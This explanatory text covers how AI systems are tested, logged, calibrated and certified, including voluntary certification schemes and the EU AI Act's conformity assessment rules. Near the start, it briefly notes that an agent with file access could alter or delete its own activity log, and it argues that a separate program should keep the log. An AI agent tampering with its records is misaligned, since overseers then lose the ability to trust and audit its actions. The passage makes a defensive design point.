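An agent's decisions depend on information that its developers do not control. Suppose the factory uses an agent to order spare parts, and the agent orders the wrong lamp after reading a supplier's web page. If the supplier has since changed the page, the investigators can't tell whether the page was wrong or the agent misread it. The log therefore has to include the page as the agent received it. Bisconti and Galisai want an agent's log to record every tool it uses, the parameters it passes to the tool and what the tool returns.

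The agent's case is also harder to rerun than the scratch detector's, whose verdict can be reproduced from the photograph and the weights. Investigators can't place the order a second time, so they have to feed the recorded responses back to the agent. But a language model may respond differently to the same input. If it opens a different page during the replay, the log contains no response for that page, and the original log is then the only evidence of what happened.

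The log also has to record on whose authority the agent acted, including its instructions, its permissions, any human approvals and any messages from other agents. A separate program should write the log to a place that the agent can't access, because an agent that can edit files could otherwise alter or delete the log.

### What an AI test can be calibrated against

A helmet laboratory can trace its measurements to an international unit. Suppose a national institute calibrates a reference accelerometer with an uncertainty of 0.3%. A calibration laboratory uses it to calibrate the helmet tester's accelerometer, which adds 0.5%, and mounting the instrument in the dummy head adds 1%. If these are independent standard deviations, the total is:

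√(0.3² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.16%

For a reading of 296 g, this is about 3.4 g. There is then about a 12% chance that the true value is above the 300 g limit, even though the helmet seems to have passed.

The accuracy of an AI system has no unit of this kind, because it is a share of correct answers. The reference is whatever determines which answers are correct. For scratches, this can be a calibrated microscope, so the labels trace back to the metre. Usually, however, inspectors label the photographs by eye and make some mistakes. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, its measured accuracy m is:

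m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Here a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. The second term covers cases where the detector and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 2% wrong labels, a detector that is 99% accurate scores only 97%.

A laboratory can correct for this if it knows e. If it re-examines 1,000 randomly chosen parts under the microscope and finds 20 wrong labels, it can estimate e at 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. This adds about the same amount to the margin for the detector's accuracy. The result is a short calibration chain with a known uncertainty. But if the detector was trained on labels from the same inspectors, it may repeat their mistakes. A detector that reproduced their labels perfectly would score 100% while misclassifying about 2% of the parts.

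No instrument can settle disagreements between labellers about properties such as the helpfulness of an answer. Metrology has a precedent in Rockwell hardness, which is defined by its measurement procedure and depends on how deeply a specified tip sinks into a metal under a specified load. Laboratories check their machines on metal blocks of known hardness. Where traceability to international units is technically impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts other references, such as clearly described, agreed methods.

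A reference dataset could serve the same purpose as the metal blocks. It might contain stored answers from a chat assistant, with marks that a panel agreed on and a published estimate of how often the panel errs. A laboratory would run its scoring program on these answers before testing a product. This check would probably have exposed the faulty answer extraction in the Singaporean mathematics test, because the program would have marked correct answers as wrong.

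Publishing such a dataset does less harm than publishing a test, because the dataset is used to check the laboratory rather than the product. A developer who trains on it gains little if the laboratory tests the product on secret questions. But the dataset can't show that the panel's idea of helpfulness is right, and it needs replacing when new systems give kinds of answers it doesn't include.

### Signed test records

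Cryptography can help readers of a test report check whether anyone has altered it and which model it describes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight in the model changes its fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The laboratory can include the fingerprints of the model, the test data and the scoring program in its report and sign the report with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the report is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it.

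Logs can be protected in a similar way by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after record n. If someone alters record 57, every fingerprint from the 57th onwards changes. The owner of the log could still recompute them all, so an outside party has to regularly receive a recent fingerprint.

Fingerprints can also show whether a factory runs the model that the laboratory tested. This check is harder for a chat assistant that runs on its provider's servers, because users can't read the weights. Some processors can sign a statement of which software and files they have loaded, but users then have to trust the processor's manufacturer. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated another approach, in which a provider proves mathematically that a model with secret weights achieved certain test results.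 Computing such a proof takes far more work than running the model, which limits its use for large models.

A test report can have a valid signature even if the test was poor. The laboratory may have signed results based on wrong labels or leaked test data, and the maker may have submitted 20 models and published only the best report. A public register could help with this selective publication if laboratories had to enter every test before it began.

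### Testability, explainability and traceability compared

Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from a French project on automated vehicles, list traceability, explainability and testability as separate aspects to assess. A system can have any one of them without the other two:

| Property | A system with only this property | Contribution to a certificate |
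|---|---|---|
| Testability | A sealed scratch detector with no logs or training records, which a laboratory can try on any part | Evidence of how often the system errs in its domain |
| Explainability | A readable formula for quality of life, used by a city that does not record which data or weights it applied | Reasons that people can examine and dispute |
| Traceability | A network that ranks job applicants by "potential" and logs everything, although nobody can explain the ranking or say what the right one would be | Evidence of which version the certificate covers and how a given output came about |

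For the scratch detector, testability matters most, because the certificate concerns the detector's error rate. Traceability comes second, since without it nobody can tell whether the factory still uses the certified version. For the ranking of applicants, perfect records would not justify a certificate of quality, but they would let a rejected applicant prove that the network had used an outdated CV.

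Even a complete record does not explain a decision. If the factory stored every intermediate number that led to the score of 0.31, an outsider could repeat the calculation exactly and still not know whether the network missed the scratch because it was short, because the paint was red or because of a reflection nearby. To find out, the engineer has to change one of these features in the photograph and see whether the score changes. In the invented case, too, the records only identified the new photographs as a possible cause, and it took ten training runs to confirm it.

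## Voluntary certification schemes

The maker of an AI scratch detector probably has no legal duty to get it certified, but may want a certificate to convince buyers. Several organisations in Europe and Asia have developed voluntary schemes. The schemes examine quite different things, and some do not lead to a certificate.

### What a certificate can cover

A certificate can cover a product, a process, a management system or a person. A factory choosing a scratch detector would learn something different from each type.

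A product certificate states that a particular version of the detector met certain requirements. If its parts, camera and lighting fall within the application domain, the factory can expect similar performance from that version, but not necessarily from the next one.

A process certificate states that the supplier develops its systems in a prescribed way, for example by keeping test photographs away from the engineers. A factory that buys a scratch-detection system from this supplier can expect the same care with the next version, but the certificate does not show how many scratches any version misses.

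A management system certificate covers how a company sets goals, assigns responsibility, handles risks and corrects mistakes. The factory can conclude that somebody at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and that complaints follow a set procedure, but it learns even less about the detector than it would from a process certificate.

People earn a personal certificate by showing that they have certain knowledge, usually in an exam. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, for example, offers one in AI testing. Such a certificate helps a company that wants to hire a tester, but a company buying an AI system can't assume that the supplier's certified tester worked on it.

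### How TÜV AUSTRIA audits a system

TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI scheme certifies products, though its auditors also examine how the maker developed them. The audit catalogue covers three areas: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy.

The software pillar includes developer training, testing, updates and access to data. It is only a baseline, and Schweighofer and colleagues write that AI systems with relevant risks need a separate certificate under a security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. In the ethics pillar, auditors first ask whether building the system is justifiable at all, then look at accessibility, discrimination and the core requirements of data protection law. A scratch detector raises few of these questions unless its camera also films workers.

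The functional requirements are the core of the audit. Their 13 sections follow a system from the first idea to daily operation:

| Section | What the auditors check | A typical finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case | Business purpose, task, people involved | The goal is unrealistic |
| 2. Quality and risk | Requirements, risk analysis, pass marks | Nobody considered that users might manipulate the system |
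| 3. Application domain | Intended use and conditions | The definition omits how the recording equipment is set up |
| 4. Data collection | Sources and labelling | Some groups are under-represented |
| 5. Data analysis | Composition and consistency | Several inputs carry the same information |
| 6. Data preparation | Good practice, reproducible steps | Categories become numbers that the model treats as quantities |
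| 7. Model development | Choice of model and measures | The test set is too small for firm conclusions |
| 8. Quantitative inspection | Statistical tests on withheld data | The test relies on wrong assumptions |
| 9. Qualitative inspection | Individual decisions and unusual cases | Developers look mainly at cases that went well |
| 10. Explainability | Use of explanations to find weaknesses | A plausible heatmap makes developers overconfident |
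| 11. Operation | Monitoring in the field | Nobody would notice a change in the inputs |
| 12. Failure handling | Fallback for unexpected inputs | The system does not log when the fallback took over |
| 13. Communication | Technical documents and user guides | The documents have no change history |

A common mistake in data preparation is to number categories that have no order. If developers code red as 1, blue as 2 and green as 3, a linear model gives green three times the effect of red. When several filters check inputs in parallel, developers often test them only together, so nobody notices if one of them does nothing.

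For the statistical test in section 8, suppose the scratch detector has to miss fewer than 2% of scratched parts, and the auditors try it on 400 randomly drawn scratched parts. At the usual 5% significance level, the detector passes if it misses no more than three.

The developers must also choose and test a method for estimating how uncertain each verdict is. A detector may be uncertain because a photograph is ambiguous, as with a hairline mark that inspectors also disagree about, or because its training data included nothing similar, as with a green part. More training photographs can help with the green part but not with the hairline mark. Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a verdict, so developers test the estimates indirectly, for instance by checking whether the detector is wrong more often when its estimated uncertainty is high. The maker must then specify what happens to uncertain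 cases.

Where fairness matters, the pass marks also limit how far the maker may trade it against accuracy. Suppose a bank can choose between two loan models. The first is 92% accurate, and its error rates for two groups differ by 8 percentage points. The second is 90% accurate, with a gap of 3 points. If the requirements are at least 89% accuracy and a gap of at most 5 points, only the second model can get a certificate. Schweighofer and colleagues want developers to set such limits before testing and to justify any method they use to reduce the gap.

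### Trusted AI and its competitors in 2026

TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA and its two research partners, develops the scheme. In December 2026 it had 56 test categories and covered systems built on generative AI as well as classical machine learning, according to pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*, a company press release. According to an earlier release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a company can start with an initial assessment and a gap analysis, which identifies unmet requirements, and continue with a technical inspection, after which TÜV AUSTRIA decides on certification.

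This is convenient for customers but puts the assessor's independence at risk. TÜV AUSTRIA can still judge the result impartially if TRUSTIFAI only lists what is missing. If TRUSTIFAI also advised the customer on how to fix the problems, TÜV AUSTRIA would later be judging advice from a company it partly owns.

A company can also stop after the inspection, without going on to certification. In November 2026, TRUSTIFAI completed an inspection of Entropia, a program from the Austrian firm Rabensteiner Engineering that helps to run biomass heating plants. According to pressetext's *Vertrauenswürdige KI für die Wärmewende*, the program forecasts heat demand and combines the forecast with a digital model of the plant to plan its operation. The inspectors checked the AI's performance guarantees and whether the maker had clearly separated the forecasts from the planning. The AI has no safety-critical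 functions, so a bad forecast should waste fuel but not endanger anyone. The release calls the result a confirmation, which is not the same as a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA.

The TÜV organisations have developed their first joint certification programme for AI, which offers three certifications. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced that the pilot phase was complete. In September, Retail-News' *TÜV entwickelt Zertifizierungen für Qualität und Sicherheit von KI* (2026) reported a phased introduction at the end of 2026, but the start has since moved to 2027. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, and the final criteria will take account of their experience (Hesse, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, 2026). In Austria, the research centre Know Center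 also certifies AI applications (ORF, *Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI*, 2026).

### The Swiss CertAInty scheme

The Swiss project that manages its requirements in Jira is called CertAInty. Zurich University of Applied Sciences runs it with the certification company CertX. The team analysed 38 laws, standards and guidelines and derived objectives from them. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which can be a process the applicant must follow, a document it must supply or a technical method it must apply. Forster and colleagues give these numbers:

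| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

Reliability has about three means of compliance per objective, and human oversight has only about one. Forster and colleagues explain that human oversight lacks established technical methods and is hard to automate. The counts are a poor measure of the scheme's strictness because they depend on how the drafters divide the requirements. An earlier version had 156 means of compliance for reliability. Fairness and data privacy were still to be added.

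The applicant first classifies its system as minimal, limited or high risk, and the certifier checks the classification. The risk class determines how rigorous the assessment will be. For reliability, the applicant must define the conditions in which the system should work and show how well its data cover them. Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, distinguish regular cases with small disturbances, harder cases with large ones, and inputs outside the domain. The applicant sets its own target ranges for coverage. For the scratch detector, a target might be at least 50 test photographs for every combination of colour, part size and lighting.

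The team found more than 55 metrics and 95 methods for reliability and selected 35 metrics and 50 methods for trials. They chose them by relevance, computing cost and the information they require. One metric, the expected calibration error (ECE), measures whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The tester sorts N verdicts into groups b of similar confidence, with n_b verdicts in each group. Suppose a detector is 95% confident about 800 photographs and gets 92% of them right. It is 70% confident about another 200 and gets 60% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044, so the detector's confidence differs from its accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average. A detector that is often wrong can still have an ECE of zero if its confidence matches its accuracy, so the ECE can only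 supplement an error rate.

### What the Swiss trials showed

Forster and colleagues report testing the scheme on two real-world uses, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that it is effective and adaptable, but give no measured results to support this.

Billeter and colleagues illustrate the workflow with a "hypothetical real-life use case" involving vehicles. They trained the object detector YOLOv5 to find seven types of vehicle, using 12,963 images from three public collections. The detector draws a box around each vehicle, and the tester compares it with a box drawn by a person. The measure, intersection over union, is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If each box covers 100 squares and they share 80, the result is 80/120, or 0.67.

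The test set was small for the rarer vehicles. The images showed 3,793 excavators but only 456 mobile cranes, and the team kept 5% of the images for testing, with the same proportions of vehicles, which left about 23 cranes. Even if the detector found all of them, the failure-free formula would show, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 12% of cranes. A certificate for this detector would need a separate limit for each type of vehicle and many more pictures of cranes.

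The project also tried its methods on applications from industrial partners. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues keep these cases anonymous in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* and illustrate the scheme with an unrelated classifier for skin lesions. They admit that little is known about how well such methods suit real environments, because researchers often test new algorithms on idealised data. The published examples show that a team can carry out the assessment, but it is still unclear whether the assessment separates reliable systems from unreliable ones.

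### Catalogues, toolkits and management standards

Germany's Fraunhofer institute IAIS published its AI assessment catalogue in 2021. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. For each of these, developers estimate how much harm a failure could do. If the risk is more than low, they set criteria, describe their measures and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, they weigh conflicts, for example when better privacy lowers accuracy. The catalogue guides developers and assessors but does not itself lead to a certificate.

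The French national testing laboratory, LNE, has certified AI processes since 2021. Its standard covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance in operation. LNE's auditors check that a company evaluates every system properly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee the results of any one system. Denzel and colleagues consider the Fraunhofer and LNE schemes detailed on processes but rather vague on technical methods. They had reason to emphasise this gap because they designed their own scheme to fill it, but the criticism fits schemes that leave the choice of test to the developer.

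MISSION KI, an initiative funded by the German government, published a quality standard in 2025 for systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. The standard breaks down values such as transparency into criteria, then indicators, then facts an assessor can observe. Makers can use it to assess their own systems. Self-assessment keeps costs low, which matters for small companies with low-risk products, but buyers then have to rely on the maker's honesty.

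Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022 and made its software freely available in 2023. AI Verify combines questions about a company's processes, organised under 11 principles, with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. Companies run the software themselves and receive a report with no pass or fail grade. A separate toolkit, Moonshot, tests language models.

In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms in its Global AI Assurance Pilot. Many of the organisations lacked suitable test data, so the testers had to create it. The pilot found that testers often need to examine intermediate steps as well as the final answer. For example, an error in an assistant's summary of a patient's records may arise because the assistant retrieved the wrong document.

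ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems. A company has to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and have its management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. Certifiers normally issue certificates for three years and return every year for a shorter audit. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

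ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for these auditors. It supplements the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and covers the AI knowledge an audit team needs and how to determine the length of an audit. Accreditation bodies can use it to check certifiers. This should make certificates from different issuers more comparable, though it doesn't change the ISO/IEC 42001 requirements for the audited company. A separate standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under the EU's AI Act.

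### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | Tests or documents | Thresholds | Explainability and traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI | Product | TÜV AUSTRIA | Both, with a statistical test | Set for each product from a risk analysis | Explanations serve to find faults; developers document every phase |
| CertAInty | Product and its development | A certifier such as CertX | Both | Applicant sets and justifies them | Explanations suited to each audience; Jira links objectives to evidence |
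| Fraunhofer catalogue | Product | Developer or outside assessor | Mainly documents, including test results | Developer sets and justifies them | Both belong to transparency |
| LNE | Development process | LNE | Documents and interviews | Fixed rules for the process, none for performance | Records of each development stage matter most |
| MISSION KI | Product below high risk | Maker or outside assessor | Mainly documents, including test results | Depend on how much protection the use requires | Both belong to transparency |
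| AI Verify | Product and related processes | Maker, or testing firms in the pilot | Both | None | Explainability has its own technical test; process checks cover records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Certification body | Documents and interviews | Company sets its own objectives | Company decides how much to explain; controls cover logs and data origin |

None of the schemes prescribes one error rate for all products, which is consistent with the argument for sectoral profiles. They differ in how much freedom they give the maker. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors can reject a requirement that ignores a serious risk, and they insist on statistical proof that the system meets its requirements. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor mainly checks whether the company set its objectives by a sound procedure and followed it.

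### Two verdicts on the scratch detector

Suppose two suppliers offer scratch detectors, and both require a miss rate below 2%. Auditors examine each supplier under Trusted AI and under ISO/IEC 42001.

The first supplier is a large company with a well-organised AI department. It assesses risks, trains its staff and reviews every complaint. Its procedure allows the company to sell a detector if the measured miss rate is below the requirement. In its test, the detector missed 6 of 400 scratched parts, or 1.5%, and the responsible manager approved the sale. An auditor can find everything in order under ISO/IEC 42001, because the company followed a reasonable procedure. A well-informed auditor might object that the procedure leaves no margin for chance, but the standard sets no significance level. Under Trusted AI the detector fails, because a detector that misses exactly 2% of scratched parts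 would do at least this well in about 31% of such tests.

The second supplier is a start-up that makes only this detector. Its engineers documented the data and the model carefully, and the detector missed 2 of 400 parts. The detector can pass the Trusted AI audit if the other sections are in order. But the founders have never written an AI policy, carried out an internal audit or held a management review, so the company would not get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001.

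A factory that needs a detector now should prefer the start-up's. If it plans to buy AI systems from the same supplier for ten years, the large company's organisation matters more, and the factory could ask the company to repeat the test with more parts. The company's detector would still narrowly fail if it missed the same share of 2,000 scratched parts, so the factory would need an even larger test or a better detector.

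### The case for and against management system certificates

The main advantage of a management system certificate is that a single audit can cover all of a company's models, and the certificate remains valid when the weights change. A company that retrains 40 models every month produces 480 versions a year. If each version instead needed the shortest test for a 2% miss rate, with 149 scratched parts and no misses, the company would need more than 71,000 scratched parts a year.

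Auditors can also find weaknesses that no test of a model would reveal. A detector may work perfectly when tested even though nobody at the company reads customers' error reports. Schweighofer and colleagues, whose own scheme centres on testing, call it an illusion that performance tests alone are enough to judge an AI system. They consider a management framework such as ISO/IEC 42001 necessary as well.

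The case against these certificates is that auditors do not measure the AI system's output. A company can follow the required risk management procedures and still sell a detector that misses one in ten scratches, if it has set itself a lenient target. The company also chooses the scope of the certificate, which may cover one department and exclude the team that built the detector. Because auditors check only a sample of the records, they may never see a model's poor test results.

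The certificate remains valid when a model is updated because it never depended on a particular model's performance. Even if the new version misses twice as many scratches, the certificate stands at least until the next audit. Supporters can plausibly argue that a well-run company would notice and correct the problem, but a buyer can check that prediction only by looking at test results.

The general rules for certifying management systems forbid companies to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might think that somebody had tested the product. Software has no packaging, but a supplier's website may show the mark next to the detector. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope of the certificate and for a test report on the version on offer.

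## Assessment required by law or agreed with governments

Certification is voluntary for the maker of a scratch detector, but the EU will require a conformity assessment for some other AI systems before anyone may sell or use them. The rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), marks the changes.

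### Which systems are high-risk

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. For example, a neural network might trigger an airbag in a cycling helmet when the rider falls. The network is high-risk because it is a safety component and the EU's law on protective equipment requires a notified body to examine such helmets.

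The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes systems used solely for matters unrelated to safety, such as convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger people. A system that detects paint scratches is therefore not high-risk. The network that detects cracks in brake discs is harder to classify. A missed crack can kill someone, but the network stays in the factory and is never a component of the car, so it probably isn't high-risk either.

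A system can also be high-risk because of its use. An annex to the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes models that rank job applicants or estimate whether people can repay a loan. Unless the system profiles people, its provider (the company that sells it under its own name) can claim an exemption if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

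### When providers may assess themselves

The assessor depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI in products under 11 EU laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has applied harmonised standards in full, otherwise a notified body |
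| The same systems when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use them | As above, but a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place |
| Systems in the other seven areas, such as credit and employment | The provider |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Assessors under the laws of those sectors |

Machinery moved to the last row of the table in 2026. The Commission now has to add requirements for AI to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

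Some product laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it also applies standards or European Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A software company that sells a loan model to banks would go through these steps:

1. It defines the model's purpose, analyses the risks and chooses metrics and thresholds.
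2. It checks its data for gaps and bias.
3. It builds in logging and a way for bank staff to overrule the model.
4. It tests the model against the thresholds and writes the technical documentation.
5. It checks that its documentation, development process and quality management system meet the requirements.
6. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the model.

No outsider examines the model before it goes on sale. ISO calls the result a first-party declaration, like the label on an American bicycle helmet. National authorities can ask for the documents later. The Commission may extend compulsory outside assessment to areas such as credit, but it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

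### What the Act requires of a system

Seven articles contain the main requirements:

| Article | Requirement | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Reduce risks to an acceptable level and test against thresholds set beforehand | The metrics, the thresholds and the acceptable risk |
| 10: Data | Use relevant, "sufficiently representative" data with as few errors as possible, and look for bias | How to show that the data are representative |
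| 11: Documentation | Before launch, write a file from which authorities can judge compliance | Anything beyond the minimum contents |
| 12: Logging | Make the system record events automatically throughout its life | Which events to record, in most cases |
| 13: Transparency | Give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits | How far the system can explain its outputs |
| 14: Human oversight | Enable people to monitor, overrule and stop the system | The specific measures |
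| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate level" of each and declare the accuracy | The level |

Article 9 comes closest to a quality criterion. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The word "probabilistic" allows for the errors such systems make, and setting the threshold beforehand prevents a provider from choosing one to fit its test results. But the Act contains no number like the 90% in China's standard for generative AI, and it does not specify which measure of fairness a loan model must satisfy, although the usual measures can conflict.

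The EU's AI Act requires that users of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. An opaque network can meet these requirements, because the Act doesn't require every high-risk system to be explainable. A separate article entitles people to an explanation, from the organisation that uses the system, of the part it played in certain decisions about them.

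The rules on record-keeping are more specific. For systems that identify people from a distance, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked it. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If six months is judged long enough for a recruitment system and a job applicant complains a year after being rejected, the provider might still have detailed documentation of the model but no record of how it handled the application.

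### How a standard creates a presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission first sends a request to standards organisations. For AI, these are CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

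When a provider follows a cited standard, authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), though they can still show that it doesn't. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

A standard on accuracy might require providers to test a loan model on at least 2,000 randomly chosen applications and report the error rate for each group of applicants. A provider that did this would know its method was acceptable. Without the standard, it would have to defend the sample size, the selection method and the choice of groups, and authorities in two countries might disagree. The standard would still leave the permitted error rate open unless its drafters set one.

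If the standards organisations deliver late or their standards fall short, the Commission may write its own "common specifications". These create the same presumption, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its alternative is at least equivalent.

### The missing standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research summary last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

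According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. The measures let some standards skip the separate final vote if national bodies had already approved the draft in the public consultation.

The Commission also proposed changing the Act. Under its original proposal, the rules for high-risk systems would have started only once standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Companies would not have had to comply without standards, but the start date would have depended on a committee in which their experts take part.

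Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The new dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

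The regulation attributes the postponement mainly to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, the requirements will apply before the standards are ready.

The postponement also exempts more systems from the requirements. A system already on the market before the requirements apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one unit is enough to qualify a design for the exemption, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

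### A management standard came first

The first finished standard was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The other standards, including those on accuracy and robustness, were still unfinished in October, according to the European Parliament.

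EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It follows Article 17 of the Act, which lists 13 aspects of a quality management system, including test procedures, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. One aspect is a list of the technical standards the provider will apply. No harmonised standard for accuracy exists yet, so the provider has to describe its own method.

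The most likely explanation for this order is that a management standard is easier to write. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, and the same complaints procedure can work for a loan model and a medical scanner. A useful accuracy standard has to deal with sampling, disagreement over correct answers and very different kinds of output. The order is therefore weak evidence that the drafters considered management more important, but it fits Bisconti and Galisai's argument that a general standard can prescribe procedures more easily than pass marks.

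For now, a provider can get official support for its procedures but not for how it measures accuracy. A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still set a lenient error limit, which is also a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001.

Even the legal effect of EN 18286 is less clear than its citation suggests. Article 40 creates the presumption for the requirements on high-risk systems in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. A sentence added in 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections, but for further standards that the Commission has to request.

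The standard doesn't help makers of face recognition systems avoid a notified body either. They may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards to show compliance with Section 2. If the rules applied today, every such system would need an outside assessor.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It refers providers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

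### The supply of notified bodies

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. The company must be independent of the providers it assesses, may not sell them consultancy and needs enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. If the authority approves the application, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it isn't.

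The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that limit what each body may assess. A body that wants to examine AI for X-ray images would need the codes for medical devices and for systems that process images and video. Separate codes cover generative AI and emerging technologies, including agents. This should prevent a body that knows only image classifiers from certifying a chat assistant, if authorities check the claimed expertise carefully.

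A notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It also gets access to the training and test data, and in some cases to the model itself. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) notes that if the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The strictness of the assessment therefore depends heavily on when an assessor considers a test inadequate, and harmonised standards would make those decisions more consistent. Certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the listed uses.

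It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the Act so far. The regulation of July 2026 gives no number, but it mentions national delays in setting up conformity assessment. To avoid a shortage, it lets bodies already notified under product laws assess high-risk AI too, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

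According to the regulation's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applications. Either way, authorities may have to process many applications in the first half of 2028.

### Openness in standard-setting

Standards can determine what counts as adequate testing, so it matters who writes them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of meetings.

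The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, without drafting or voting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission stressed that it decides whether to cite a standard, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards.

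On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's final review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is less suited to catching a lenient one, because the Act only requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a committee recommended a small test sample, outsiders would want to know whether the experts who argued for it worked for companies that would have to pay for a larger one. Publishing the experts' affiliations would not prove that anyone acted from self-interest, and it might make some experts speak less freely. But it takes little effort, and the standard has legal effects for people outside the committee.

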